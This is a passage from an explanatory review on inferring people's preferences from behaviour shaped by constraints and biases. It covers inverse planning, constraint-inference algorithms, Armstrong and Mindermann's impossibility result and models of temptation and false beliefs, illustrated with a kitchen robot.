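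The calculation also assumes that the blanket kept her from using her hands, though she could have let go of it. Suppose that, with the blanket round her, she would use her head with probability 0.98 if doing so had an advantage and 0.8 if it did not. The posterior probability of an advantage then rises slightly, from 0.1 to 0.12. When a constraint makes the alternative harder but not impossible, the action is still weak evidence that it has an advantage.

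Baker and colleagues simulated a maze version of the experiment. They showed their model an agent taking the same three curved paths to an end point, with or without an obstacle in the way. The model could explain the paths by a simple goal, reaching the end point, or by a complex one, reaching it through a particular spot on the way. Its prior favoured simple goals. With the obstacle, the model predicted that the agent would go straight once the way was clear. Without the obstacle, only the complex goal explained the curve, so the model predicted another curved path.

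The 2009 paper found that adults make similar inferences. Sixteen people watched an agent move through a maze towards one of three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the agent's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the agent went round a solid wall, people rated two of the goals about equally likely. When it went round a wall with a gap, they treated the detour as evidence against the goal it could have reached faster through the gap, and rated that goal less likely.

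The best inverse-planning model, which allowed the agent to change its goal on the way, correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings, but a crude rule that used only the agent's latest step reached 0.96. Their predictions differed mainly on a small set of clips in which the latest step was ambiguous and the earlier choice between gap and detour was informative. On those clips people used the earlier choice, as inverse planning predicts, which is stronger evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlation.

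### The learner's own costs

To decide whether to copy, the infant must weigh the likely benefit of using her head against the extra effort. Suppose that using the head, if it has an advantage, gives a benefit of 3 units, and that leaning down to the lamp takes 1 unit more effort than reaching out a hand. She should copy when the probability of an advantage times the benefit exceeds the extra effort. After the free-hands demonstration, the posterior probability of an advantage is 0.67, so the expected benefit is 0.67 × 3 ≈ 2 units and she should copy. After the blanket demonstration, the expected benefit is 0.3 units, so she should use her hand.

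The infant's own situation can reverse either answer. If leaning down is hard enough to take her 4 units of effort, she should use her hand whatever the adult did. If she would have to drop a toy to use her hand, her head may be the easier method, and she should then use it even though she has no reason to think it special. If she has time, she can also try both methods, which takes little effort and settles the question better than reasoning does.

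The robot's case differs because it is working for the woman. It should keep her reward function but replace her constraints with its own, then choose the available action she would value most. This gives the right answers for the plates and the cup if the robot has separated what she wants from the effort her actions take. If it records her rest as a general dislike of long spells of work, it will avoid them for a reason that applies only to her.

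### When the constraint is out of sight

Suppose that the table hides the adult's hands. The infant thinks there is a 0.3 chance that they are occupied. There are now four combinations to weigh:

| Head has an advantage | Hands occupied | Prior × probability of using the head | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.030 | 0.08 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063 | 0.16 |
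| No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.270 | 0.68 |
| No | No | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.032 | 0.08 |

Seeing the head touch raises the probability that the head has an advantage from 0.1 to 0.24, and the probability that something occupies her hands from 0.3 to 0.76. Infants seemed to make the second kind of inference when a shape jumped behind a screen and they expected to find a block there.

If the adult then stands up and the infant sees the blanket, the probability of an advantage falls back from 0.24 to 0.1, although nothing about the lamp has changed. The blanket is enough to explain the action, so the action is no longer evidence of an advantage. Statisticians call this explaining away. Conversely, seeing two empty hands would raise the probability to 0.67.

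When the infant can't see the demonstrator's hands, her conclusion depends heavily on how common she thinks occupied hands are. If she gives them a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the same head touch leaves her thinking that using the head is about as likely as not to have an advantage. A robot that rarely considers hidden injuries, pain or poor eyesight will mistake their effects for preferences.

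### What effort reveals

Constraints can reveal preferences as well as hide them. In the naive utility calculus, a theory that the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues set out in 2016, observers assume that people weigh the reward of an outcome against what it takes to reach it, and act when the reward is larger. Observers can then infer the least someone could want an outcome from what they are willing to go through for it, and the most they could want it from what they refuse to go through.

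*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a set of animated tests for machines, illustrates the method with a scenario from earlier research on infants. An agent climbs a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but gives up when the obstacle is very large. For a second object, it climbs a small obstacle but gives up at a medium one. If the three obstacles take 1, 3 and 6 units of effort, the first object is worth between 3 and 6 units to the agent and the second between 1 and 3. An observer should therefore expect the agent to choose the first object when both are easy to reach.

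Giving up does not by itself show whether the agent didn't want the object enough or couldn't climb that high. Comparing the objects avoids this ambiguity, because the agent had the same abilities and faced the medium obstacle both times, but climbed it for only one object.

The same comparison works in the kitchen. The woman's injury cannot explain why she treated the cup differently from the plates, unless the cup was harder to load. The sling makes her small loads uninformative, but it makes her choice to wash the cup by hand more informative. Suppose that washing a cup by hand takes her 2 units of effort with two good arms and 5 with one. On an ordinary evening, the robot could conclude that keeping the cup out of the dishwasher was worth at least 2 units to her, and on this one that it was worth at least 5.

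### Machines on the infants' tests

*AGENT* tests both of these inferences and two simpler ones, about which object an agent prefers and whether it takes the efficient path. A program watches an agent behave in a characteristic way and then rates how surprising a new clip is. Its score is the share of clip pairs in which it rates the surprising clip above the expected one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the hidden-constraint test, a version of the infants' screen study, the screen falls to reveal either a barrier that justifies the agent's detour or a scene that does not, such as a wall with an open doorway.

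Shu and colleagues compared people with an inverse planner that had a built-in physics simulator and with a neural network that learned to predict agents' movements from examples. When both programs had trained on every type of scene, the planner scored 0.90 on hidden constraints and the network 0.89, while individual people scored 0.92. When the researchers left one type of scene out of training and tested on it, the planner scored 0.86 and the network 0.69. On the test of effort and preference, the planner scored 0.94 and the network 0.48, no better than guessing. The network had learned regularities in the training scenes that did not hold elsewhere. The planner had an advantage, however, because its designers had given it the principle being tested. Both programs also received the exact positions of objects instead of having to find them in the video.

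*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, by Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues, uses the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to compare infants with machines. The study collected 288 responses from 11-month-olds to six animated tasks and gave the same tasks to three neural networks, two of which used behaviour cloning. In one task, an agent repeatedly went to the same object, and then the two objects on screen swapped places. Infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object, apparently because they had learned which object it was after. The networks had learned where the agent went, so their measured surprise was higher when it followed its usual object to the new place.

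The infants' results were less consistent than this contrast suggests. They looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks, the one with the swapped objects and one in which an efficient agent began to take needless detours. Infants showed no reliable surprise in a companion task, where an agent that had taken needless detours from the start took another. But the difference between the two detour tasks was not significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that infants of this age treat an unexplained detour as a sign of something lasting about the agent.

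These machine scores are a poor guide to current models, which train on vastly more data. More recent studies test related abilities. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, asked four models about people's intentions in 30 images. The models often struggled with complicated scenes such as bullying or cheating, and smaller ones sometimes named the right intention from the wrong visual cue. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that multimodal models do substantially worse than people on basic visual tasks, such as tracking and spatial understanding, that children can solve with little or no language. Neither study varies whether a constraint explains an action. Poor vision would still make it harder to tell choice from constraint, since a model that overlooks the gap in a wall will treat a chosen detour as forced. A fair test of current models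 would need new scenes, because published accounts of the blanket and the lamp are probably in their training text.

### Searching for the missing constraint

Inverse reinforcement learning normally treats the constraints as known and infers the reward. In constraint inference, the designer instead supplies a reward function and a model of the world with no special restrictions, and the algorithm searches for restrictions that would explain why people behave differently from what the model predicts.

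Scobee and Sastry (2019) gave the approach its standard form in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose people can walk from the table to the sink by three routes. Based on the lengths of the routes, the unrestricted model assigns a probability of 70% to taking a narrow gap by the stove, 20% to going round the table and 10% to going through the hall. The robot watches ten walks, seven round the table and three through the hall. If it assumes the gap is closed, the other two routes share all the probability, so each becomes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely, and the ten walks together become about 170,000 times as likely. The robot cannot assume the hall is closed, because three people walked through it.

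The most likely constraint is the one that rules out as much expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything that people actually did. Taken to its limit, this rule would forbid every action that nobody had demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit, and stop when the improvement falls below a threshold.

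The researchers tested the method on 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. The reward function came from earlier walks across the empty floor. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three clear patches of floor as forbidden. In simulations, such false alarms became rarer with more demonstrations and a stricter threshold. The method can also miss real constraints. If people would hardly ever take an action anyway, its absence is almost no evidence that the action is forbidden. The algorithm will also miss a rule if even one demonstration breaks it.

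Later work has relaxed several of these conditions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced lists of forbidden grid squares with constraints represented by a neural network, which suits continuous movement. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) aims to reduce the number of demonstrations needed by seeking out the most informative ones. It includes tests on a robot arm.

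Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that the reward is known and shared by everyone. Their algorithm sorts demonstrators into groups with different preferences and looks for constraints that apply to all of them. They tested it on paths through a simulated grid, ten from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. Neither agent could enter water. The algorithm recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither agent had happened to visit. Shah and colleagues warn that, with a badly chosen threshold, the algorithm will treat ground that people merely dislike as forbidden.

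Allowing for different tastes did little to help the algorithm find the walls. Over 50 runs, the average error in the inferred constraints was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 when the algorithm had to treat everyone alike, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Looking for what all demonstrators have in common is still useful in the kitchen, because one person may avoid the gap by the stove out of habit, but ten people avoiding it suggests a reason that applies to everyone.

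### A rule or an inability

That shared reason could still be of two different kinds. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited", and illustrate both with a car. Its driver never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because the engine can't. The algorithm records both limits as sets of things that never happen. But a learner with a stronger engine may accelerate harder, though it should still keep to the speed limit. Confusing the two kinds of limit would make it either discard the value behind the speed limit or copy an artifact of the weaker engine.

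Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from the view that constraints typically come from morals, norms or rules. Their algorithm gives each constraint a penalty instead of an outright ban, so it can represent a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. This offers a partial way to tell rules from physical limits, because high stakes can make people break a rule but cannot give a car a stronger engine. It fails for rules that people keep however high the stakes, and for limits that people can exceed by accepting some harm. For example, the woman might lift a stack with her injured arm if the kitchen were on fire.

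Even when a learner knows that a constraint reflects a real danger, the demonstrator's limits can affect how large that danger appears. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider someone driving through a forest, where the true constraint is not to hit the trees. A good driver also avoids a margin around the trees, made up of every position from which she could no longer brake or turn in time, so the demonstrations never show those positions either. Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies are exactly the same whether the driver must avoid only the trees or the margin as well. Under idealised conditions, constraint inference therefore recovers the trees and the margin together, and the size of the margin depends on how quickly the demonstrator's car responds.

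A simulation of two cars steering round a circular obstacle approximately confirmed this. The inferred danger zone was larger for the car that was worse at turning and changing speed. So a nimble robot that learns from a clumsy demonstrator will be too cautious, because it treats her margin as part of the obstacle and then adds its own stopping distance. In the kitchen, it would stay as far from the hot stove as a woman who cannot steady herself with her right arm.

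Qadri and colleagues propose a remedy but have not yet tested it. They would collect demonstrations from systems with different abilities, infer a danger zone from each, and keep only the area that all the zones share. The margins would largely drop out because they differ between demonstrators, while the tree would remain because it is in every zone. The same procedure could remove the effect of the sling if the robot also watched people with two good arms. It could not remove the effect of a limit that every demonstrator has, such as having only two hands, because that limit would shape every zone the same way.

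## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from limitations

The calculations so far relied on assumptions about how people get from what they want to what they do. Inverse planning started from the assumption that the woman in the kitchen takes better actions more often, and Scobee and Sastry's algorithm started from a known reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of data can replace such assumptions.

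The learner in this setup already knows the person's whole policy, so watching her longer would teach it nothing, and it knows how the world responds to each action. It only has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, which contains all her limits, including the sling and any false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner produces exactly that policy when given that reward function.

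The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Even a complete record of what the woman does therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

### Five explanations of one evening

Here are five pairs that all fit the way she clears the table.

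| Planner | Reward function | What the robot should do, if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always takes the best action | 1 for each thing she did, 0 for anything else | Copy everything, including the rest |
| Perverse: always takes the worst action | −1 for each thing she did, 0 for anything else | Anything except what she did |
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, or nothing |
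| Sensible, but with one usable arm | Clean dishes, an undamaged cup, no needless delay | Carry stacks, skip the rest, wash the cup by hand |
| The sensible planner, reversed | Dirty dishes, a damaged cup, needless delay | Leave the plates and ruin the cup |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. With the perfect planner, the woman has no limits and loves carrying single plates. With the perverse planner, she hates everything she did that evening, so the robot would try to please her by carrying stacks, which would be right only by accident, and by putting the cup in the dishwasher.

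In the last pair, the planner reverses whatever reward function it receives and then acts rationally on the result. Given a reward function that favours dirty dishes, it washes them, because the reversed function favours clean ones.

Waiting for her sling to come off would not help, because a policy already covers every situation, including evenings without a sling. If she then carries stacks, her behaviour still fits a perfect planner who likes single plates when she has a sling and stacks when she doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

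### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Many curves pass through the same set of points, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. A learner could likewise prefer the simplest planners and reward functions. The formal version of this preference measures a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and typically halves its prior probability for every extra bit. One might expect a perverse planner, or a reward function that lists everything the woman ever does, to need a long program.

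Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations does not identify the right planner and reward function. A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any program for a compatible pair, meaning one that produces the observed policy, into a program for that policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy. The indifferent planner is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The perfect planner needs a line of code that picks the highest-scoring action, and its reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't.

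The sensible pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify what the chocolate and the wine were really worth to each person. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, but they do not prove it.

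The conjecture could be wrong, and the shortest description of what the woman does could be her actual wishes combined with her actual limits. Even then, the degenerate pairs could reuse that description and add a few instructions of their own, so they would be nearly as simple. Which pair was a few bits shorter would depend on the programming language rather than on anything about the woman.

The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It differs from the sensible pair only by two minus signs, so the robot cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether she wants the cup intact or ruined. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but one could build others by using the indifferent planner in some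 situations and the perfect planner in the rest.

### What people assume about one another

People infer one another's wishes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they are about what counts as reasonable behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be.

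A designer can build a few such assumptions into the kitchen robot, and they narrow the possible planners considerably. If people rarely work against their own purposes, the robot can rule out the perverse and reversed planners. If people who wanted different things would act differently, it can rule out the indifferent planner. If an injured arm makes some things hard for anyone, it can rule out the perfect planner.

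But people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Even the order of questions can change how someone judges their own values. Shared assumptions may therefore be enough to interpret the example of the plates, but not the behaviour of someone who works every weekend and may either love the job or be unable to say no.

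Evidence of the person's internal reasoning could also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet, which ends the round. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could see her calculation and tell what each part of it stood for would know whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand would be easier in practice, although interpreting that also takes normative assumptions.

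### Learning the planner from data

A designer may know something about how people fall short without knowing exactly how. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether this partial knowledge is enough. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn a demonstrator's systematic errors from examples instead of having a designer specify them.

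The researchers assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption is not sufficient, because someone who consistently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who consistently tries to avoid it and fails. One version of their method therefore also assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its planner and its reward estimates together to fit the demonstrator. The other version assumed that the researchers knew what the demonstrator wanted in some tasks. The network learned how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 of these tasks, then used this to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

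The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids with seven squares carrying rewards or penalties. One kind of agent was optimal, and five had a systematic error such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each kind had a version that always took the action it considered best and a noisy version that sometimes took worse ones. A method's score was the reward a perfect planner would collect if it planned with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

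| What the method assumed about the demonstrator | Average score over all twelve |
|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Close to optimal, errors learned | 86.4% |
| Known rewards in some tasks, errors learned | 89.5% |

Learning the errors was therefore better on average than assuming the wrong ones. When the network did not first imitate a perfect planner, the score of the close-to-optimal version fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, as one would expect from the theorem.

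For the six demonstrators without noise, however, learning the errors from known rewards scored 86.6%, the same as assuming there were none. The whole advantage over that assumption came from the noisy demonstrators. An exact planning algorithm that did not try to learn errors averaged 95.8% on the six without noise, even though five of them had a systematic error. Shah and colleagues suggest that results like these occur because the learner can find out where the best square is without understanding the route, as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it. Similarly, many mistakes in how the woman in the kitchen carries plates would not matter to a robot that only had to learn where the plates go.

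The exact algorithm averaged only 48.1% with noise. The neural network handled noise better but planned less accurately, scoring 86.9% on the optimal demonstrator against the exact algorithm's 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers will need to combine learning from data with what they already know about human errors. Better networks would reduce the loss of accuracy, but we would still learn little about people from the experiment, because their errors may change from one task to the next.

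If the learner does know the planner, a limitation can even help it infer what someone values. *Human irrationality (2021)* gives the example of someone standing near a dangerous hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that knows she is an optimist can therefore infer her preference, while one that thinks she is rational would have trouble explaining why she went near the hole.

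### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

A planner that is nearly right can still lead to a badly wrong reward function. For a Boltzmann-rational person making a single choice, the probabilities of two actions a and b determine how much more she values one than the other:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × log(π(a) / π(b))

Suppose that β is 1 and that the woman washes the cup by hand on 99 evenings out of 100. The robot will infer that washing it by hand is worth 4.6 units more to her than using the dishwasher. But perhaps she almost always uses the dishwasher by mistake, and without slips she would wash the cup by hand on 9,999 evenings out of 10,000. The true difference would then be 9.2 units, so an error of about one percentage point in the robot's model of her behaviour would have halved its estimate. If she had washed the cup by hand on only half of the evenings, an error of one percentage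 point would have changed the estimate by only 0.04 units.

Small errors in the model therefore matter most for things people almost always do. These often include the things they care about most, such as not leaving a child alone near a hot stove.

An error in β alone is milder. The robot scales all the values by the same factor, so it still ranks the woman's options correctly. This causes trouble only when the robot has to compare her preferences with something it has measured separately, such as the wishes of another member of the household.

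Shah and colleagues measured how badly a learner can do when it assumes the wrong planner. When the demonstrator had no systematic error but chose noisily, assuming this kind of noise gave a score of 90.7%, while assuming perfect choices gave 8.5%. They also describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumes students put immediate pleasure first may conclude that this student enjoys writing late at night, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

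### The same wishes in different circumstances

Economists have worked on a closely related problem since the 1980s. In dynamic discrete choice, they try to infer people's preferences from a series of decisions, often to predict how people would respond to a new government policy such as a tax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. But economists usually assume that choices look random because people choose the best option for reasons the researcher cannot see, while in inverse reinforcement learning the randomness is part of the person's policy.

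Both fields also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when the planner is fixed. If r is one that fits, so is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

where s is the current situation, s′ is a possible next one, and the sum runs over all of them. The probability that action a leads to s′ is p(s′ | s, a), γ is how much the next step counts compared with this one, and h can be any function that assigns a number to each situation.

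For example, let γ be 1, and let h be 3 in the kitchen and 0 in the dining room. The woman then gets 3 extra units whenever she pushes open the kitchen door and loses 3 whenever she leaves. As long as she comes back from every trip, these cancel out, and her choices are the same as before. Now suppose a robot uses this reward function in another house, where the kitchen door is locked. It gets 3 units every time it pushes the door and never loses them, because it never gets in and so never leaves, and it will therefore keep pushing.

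Watching the woman in the second house would have prevented this, because she would try the locked door once and then go round. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments can determine the reward function, except for a constant added to every reward, if actions have different enough consequences in the two environments.

Alternatively, the researcher can assume that one action in each situation has a known value. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, the researchers assumed that giving up the story was worth zero, which let them work out the value of reading on. If such an assumption is wrong, the error can go unnoticed. Suppose the robot assumes that sitting down is worth nothing to the woman, but she is tired and enjoys it. The model can still match her behaviour perfectly but predict wrongly when her circumstances change.

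None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, who say that observing a person in more environments does not necessarily remove the ambiguity they describe. Cao's proof assumes the form of the planner is known, while Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner. The robot can learn from the sling coming off only if it assumes that her wishes and her way of planning have stayed the same and only the constraint has changed. That assumption is usually reasonable over a few weeks, but it would be wrong if pain had changed what she enjoys.

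Researchers can also identify a limitation when they know the reward function. Axel Anderson and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, assumed that professional tennis players want to win each service game. With that assumption, they inferred from the direction of the serves what the players believed about their chances, and they attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. This is similar to learning a planner from tasks with known rewards, except that the demonstrators are people.

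Tennis is unusual in that nearly everyone agrees on what the players want. Rawat and Rust say that relatively little work has still been done on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on whether these people fall short because they cannot find the best action or because they have false beliefs. Inferred rewards can still be useful. Researchers working with Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Drivers mostly know their roads and want to arrive, so the usual assumptions about them are probably nearly right.

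### Separating altruism from self-interest

A cook who hands another cook an onion may care how the other does, or may just like handing things over. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate these motives by observing the same individuals with different people. In their model, a person's total reward is her own reward plus λ times the average of everyone else's. She values the others' welfare as much as her own when λ is 1, is indifferent to their welfare when λ is 0, and wants them to do badly when λ is negative.

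A learner can provably determine λ exactly by observing each individual in two groups, provided that the groups differ enough in how they change the consequences of that individual's actions. Suppose the learner has overestimated how much a cook cares about others. In the first group, it might still explain her behaviour by adjusting its estimate of what she wants for herself. But her companions in the second group want different things, so the same adjustment fails to explain what she does there.

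In simulated three-player games, the best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with demonstrations from four different groups and 0.352 with the same total number from only one group. Random guessing would give an error of 1. Villin and Dimitrakakis then simulated a kitchen where two of three slightly spiteful chefs worked each shift, and used the inferred rewards to build helpful partners for the chefs. When an earlier method inferred the rewards from only one pair of chefs, making the partner more altruistic did not help the other chef and sometimes made things worse.

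The proof assumes that everyone is equally rational, that they know one another's rewards, and that no player has a built-in advantage. A chef with an injured arm breaks the last assumption. She might rarely pass an onion because reaching across hurts, and the model can represent this only as a preference.

### Learning a group's altruism from a game

The same difficulty affects a study with human players. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a version of the video game Overcooked, in which players have a minute to make as much onion soup as they can. A second cook, whose onions were much further from the stove, kept asking for help. Players did not know that this cook was a computer program. They could leave onions for it on a shared counter, but this took time away from making their own soup.

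In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. The difference was statistically significant in that round but not in the later ones. Even in the first round, it was small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21).

Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group from the first round. They then gave a program the inferred values in a new task, where it could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. Relative to a value of 1 for having the resource itself, the other agent having it was worth 0.27 in the Latino version and 0.08 in the White version, and the Latino version donated more. The method can therefore carry a difference from one task to another, but the researchers had decided by hand that onions in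 the first task corresponded to money in the second. They did not ask people from the two groups to play the donation game, so it is unknown whether people would have differed in the same way.

Attributing the difference to values requires assuming that both groups turn their wishes into actions in the same way. Differences in skill at the game could make that assumption false. A quick player loses little time by helping, so she may give more without caring more. A slow player can also look generous, because the study counted onions given per soup delivered. If two players each give away one onion, but one delivers four soups and the other delivers two, the faster player scores 0.25 and the slower player scores 0.5.

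Some features of the study limit this problem. Every player had to show that they could move, cook and deliver before starting. The inference also used only the stretch between picking up an onion and putting it down, so it did not directly depend on the number of soups. But the researchers deleted the moments when players stood still, which might have shown who was struggling. The groups also differed in gender, since women made up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players. Oliveira and colleagues say that gender may have influenced helping, but they do not list skill among the study's limitations.

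None of this shows that skill explains the result, and the direction of the difference fits earlier research on the two groups. But the possibility matters because Rajesh Rao, the senior author, suggests in a University of Washington announcement (2025) that companies could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. If part of the difference came from practice with video games, the model would learn that part as if it were a cultural value.

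A round without the second cook would help settle the matter. With nobody to help, players would have little to aim for except making soup, so their speed would mostly reflect their ability. The researchers could then fit a separate planner to each group, or compare players of equal speed, and see whether the difference in giving remained.

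## Learning goals from people with false beliefs, short foresight or little time to think

Behaviour alone does not show how people fall short of their goals, so designers have to supply some of that knowledge. Researchers have mostly studied mental limits one at a time. They build a planner that has the limit, use it to infer what someone wants from their behaviour, and often compare its conclusions with those of human observers. Observers can also misjudge what a stranger wants, but researchers rely on them because nobody can measure those wishes directly.

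### Temptation

If a smoker wishes he could quit, a learner might predict every cigarette he lights and still misjudge what he values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to argue that learners should model such lapses explicitly. A learner that treats them as random noise will conclude, after seeing him smoke often enough, that he prefers smoking to quitting.

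Their model of impatience is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and each step is one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

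A sophisticated planner expects that she may change her mind and plans around it, while a naive planner doesn't. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest way to the café, which leads past the more distant branch, and ends up eating a doughnut there. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the nearer branch. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer way that avoids that branch and reaches the café.

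Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 units and a meal at the café is worth 10. The nearer doughnut branch is 5 steps away and the other is 6. The café is 7 steps away by the direct route and 8 by the long route. At the start, the nearest doughnut is worth 6/6 = 1, while the meal is worth 10/8 = 1.25 by the direct route and 10/9 = 1.11 by the long route. Alice is naive, so she takes the direct route. When she reaches the door of the branch 6 steps away, the doughnut is worth its full 6 units and the meal, one step further on, is worth only 10/2 = 5, so she goes in. Beth knows the direct route would end in a doughnut, so she compares the long route, at 1.11, with the nearest doughnut, at 1, and takes the long route.

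A learner that knows the distances, Alice's impatience and the value of a doughnut can infer from her choice how much the meal is worth to her. If Alice is naive, it must be worth between 8 and 12 units. Below 8 she would have gone to the nearer branch, and above 12 she would have walked past the second one. The learner concludes that she prefers the café, although she ate a doughnut.

People reason similarly. Evans and colleagues showed each of 120 people one of the two walks, after two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone eat doughnuts on two trips and reach the café on a third by taking Beth's detour. The model gave a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants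 thought the person did. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points (the paper gives 7), so the responses are compatible with an even split, but they do show that many people don't simply count choices.

### False beliefs and things overlooked

Beth's long route also passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and she didn't know, she may have gone that way for noodles and settled for the café.

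To allow for this, the model of Evans and colleagues plans from what the person believes and updates those beliefs as she sees more of the town. If Beth was fairly sure that the noodle shop was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains her route, but if she knew it was closed, the route gives no evidence about whether she likes noodles. The same model can explain a walk to a closed café, which the teleological stance could not.

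In a further experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of one of the walks without knowing what the walker believed. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also gave these explanations higher probabilities, because temptation accounts for the walks only if the value of the meal falls within a narrow range, like the 8 to 12 units above. When several explanations fit the behaviour, the model assigns a probability to each.

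People also save effort by leaving things out of their picture of a situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who loves the coffee at a bakery in an enclosed courtyard. She doesn't realise she could reach the bakery through an unlocked building, so she buys her coffee at a fast-food restaurant. A learner that assumes she knows about the route will infer that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

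Rane and colleagues turned the story into grid puzzles with easily missed gaps in the obstacles. One simulated walker overlooked the gaps, so she reached her preferred goal in only one of three grids. A learner that inferred only the reward was confident that she preferred the other goal, while one that also inferred whether she had noticed the gaps identified her preference correctly. Of 100 people who saw the same walks, 70% identified it correctly, compared with at least 98% in the three easier cases. But the instructions had told them that some walkers would overlook the gaps, so the experiment doesn't show that people would think of this by themselves.

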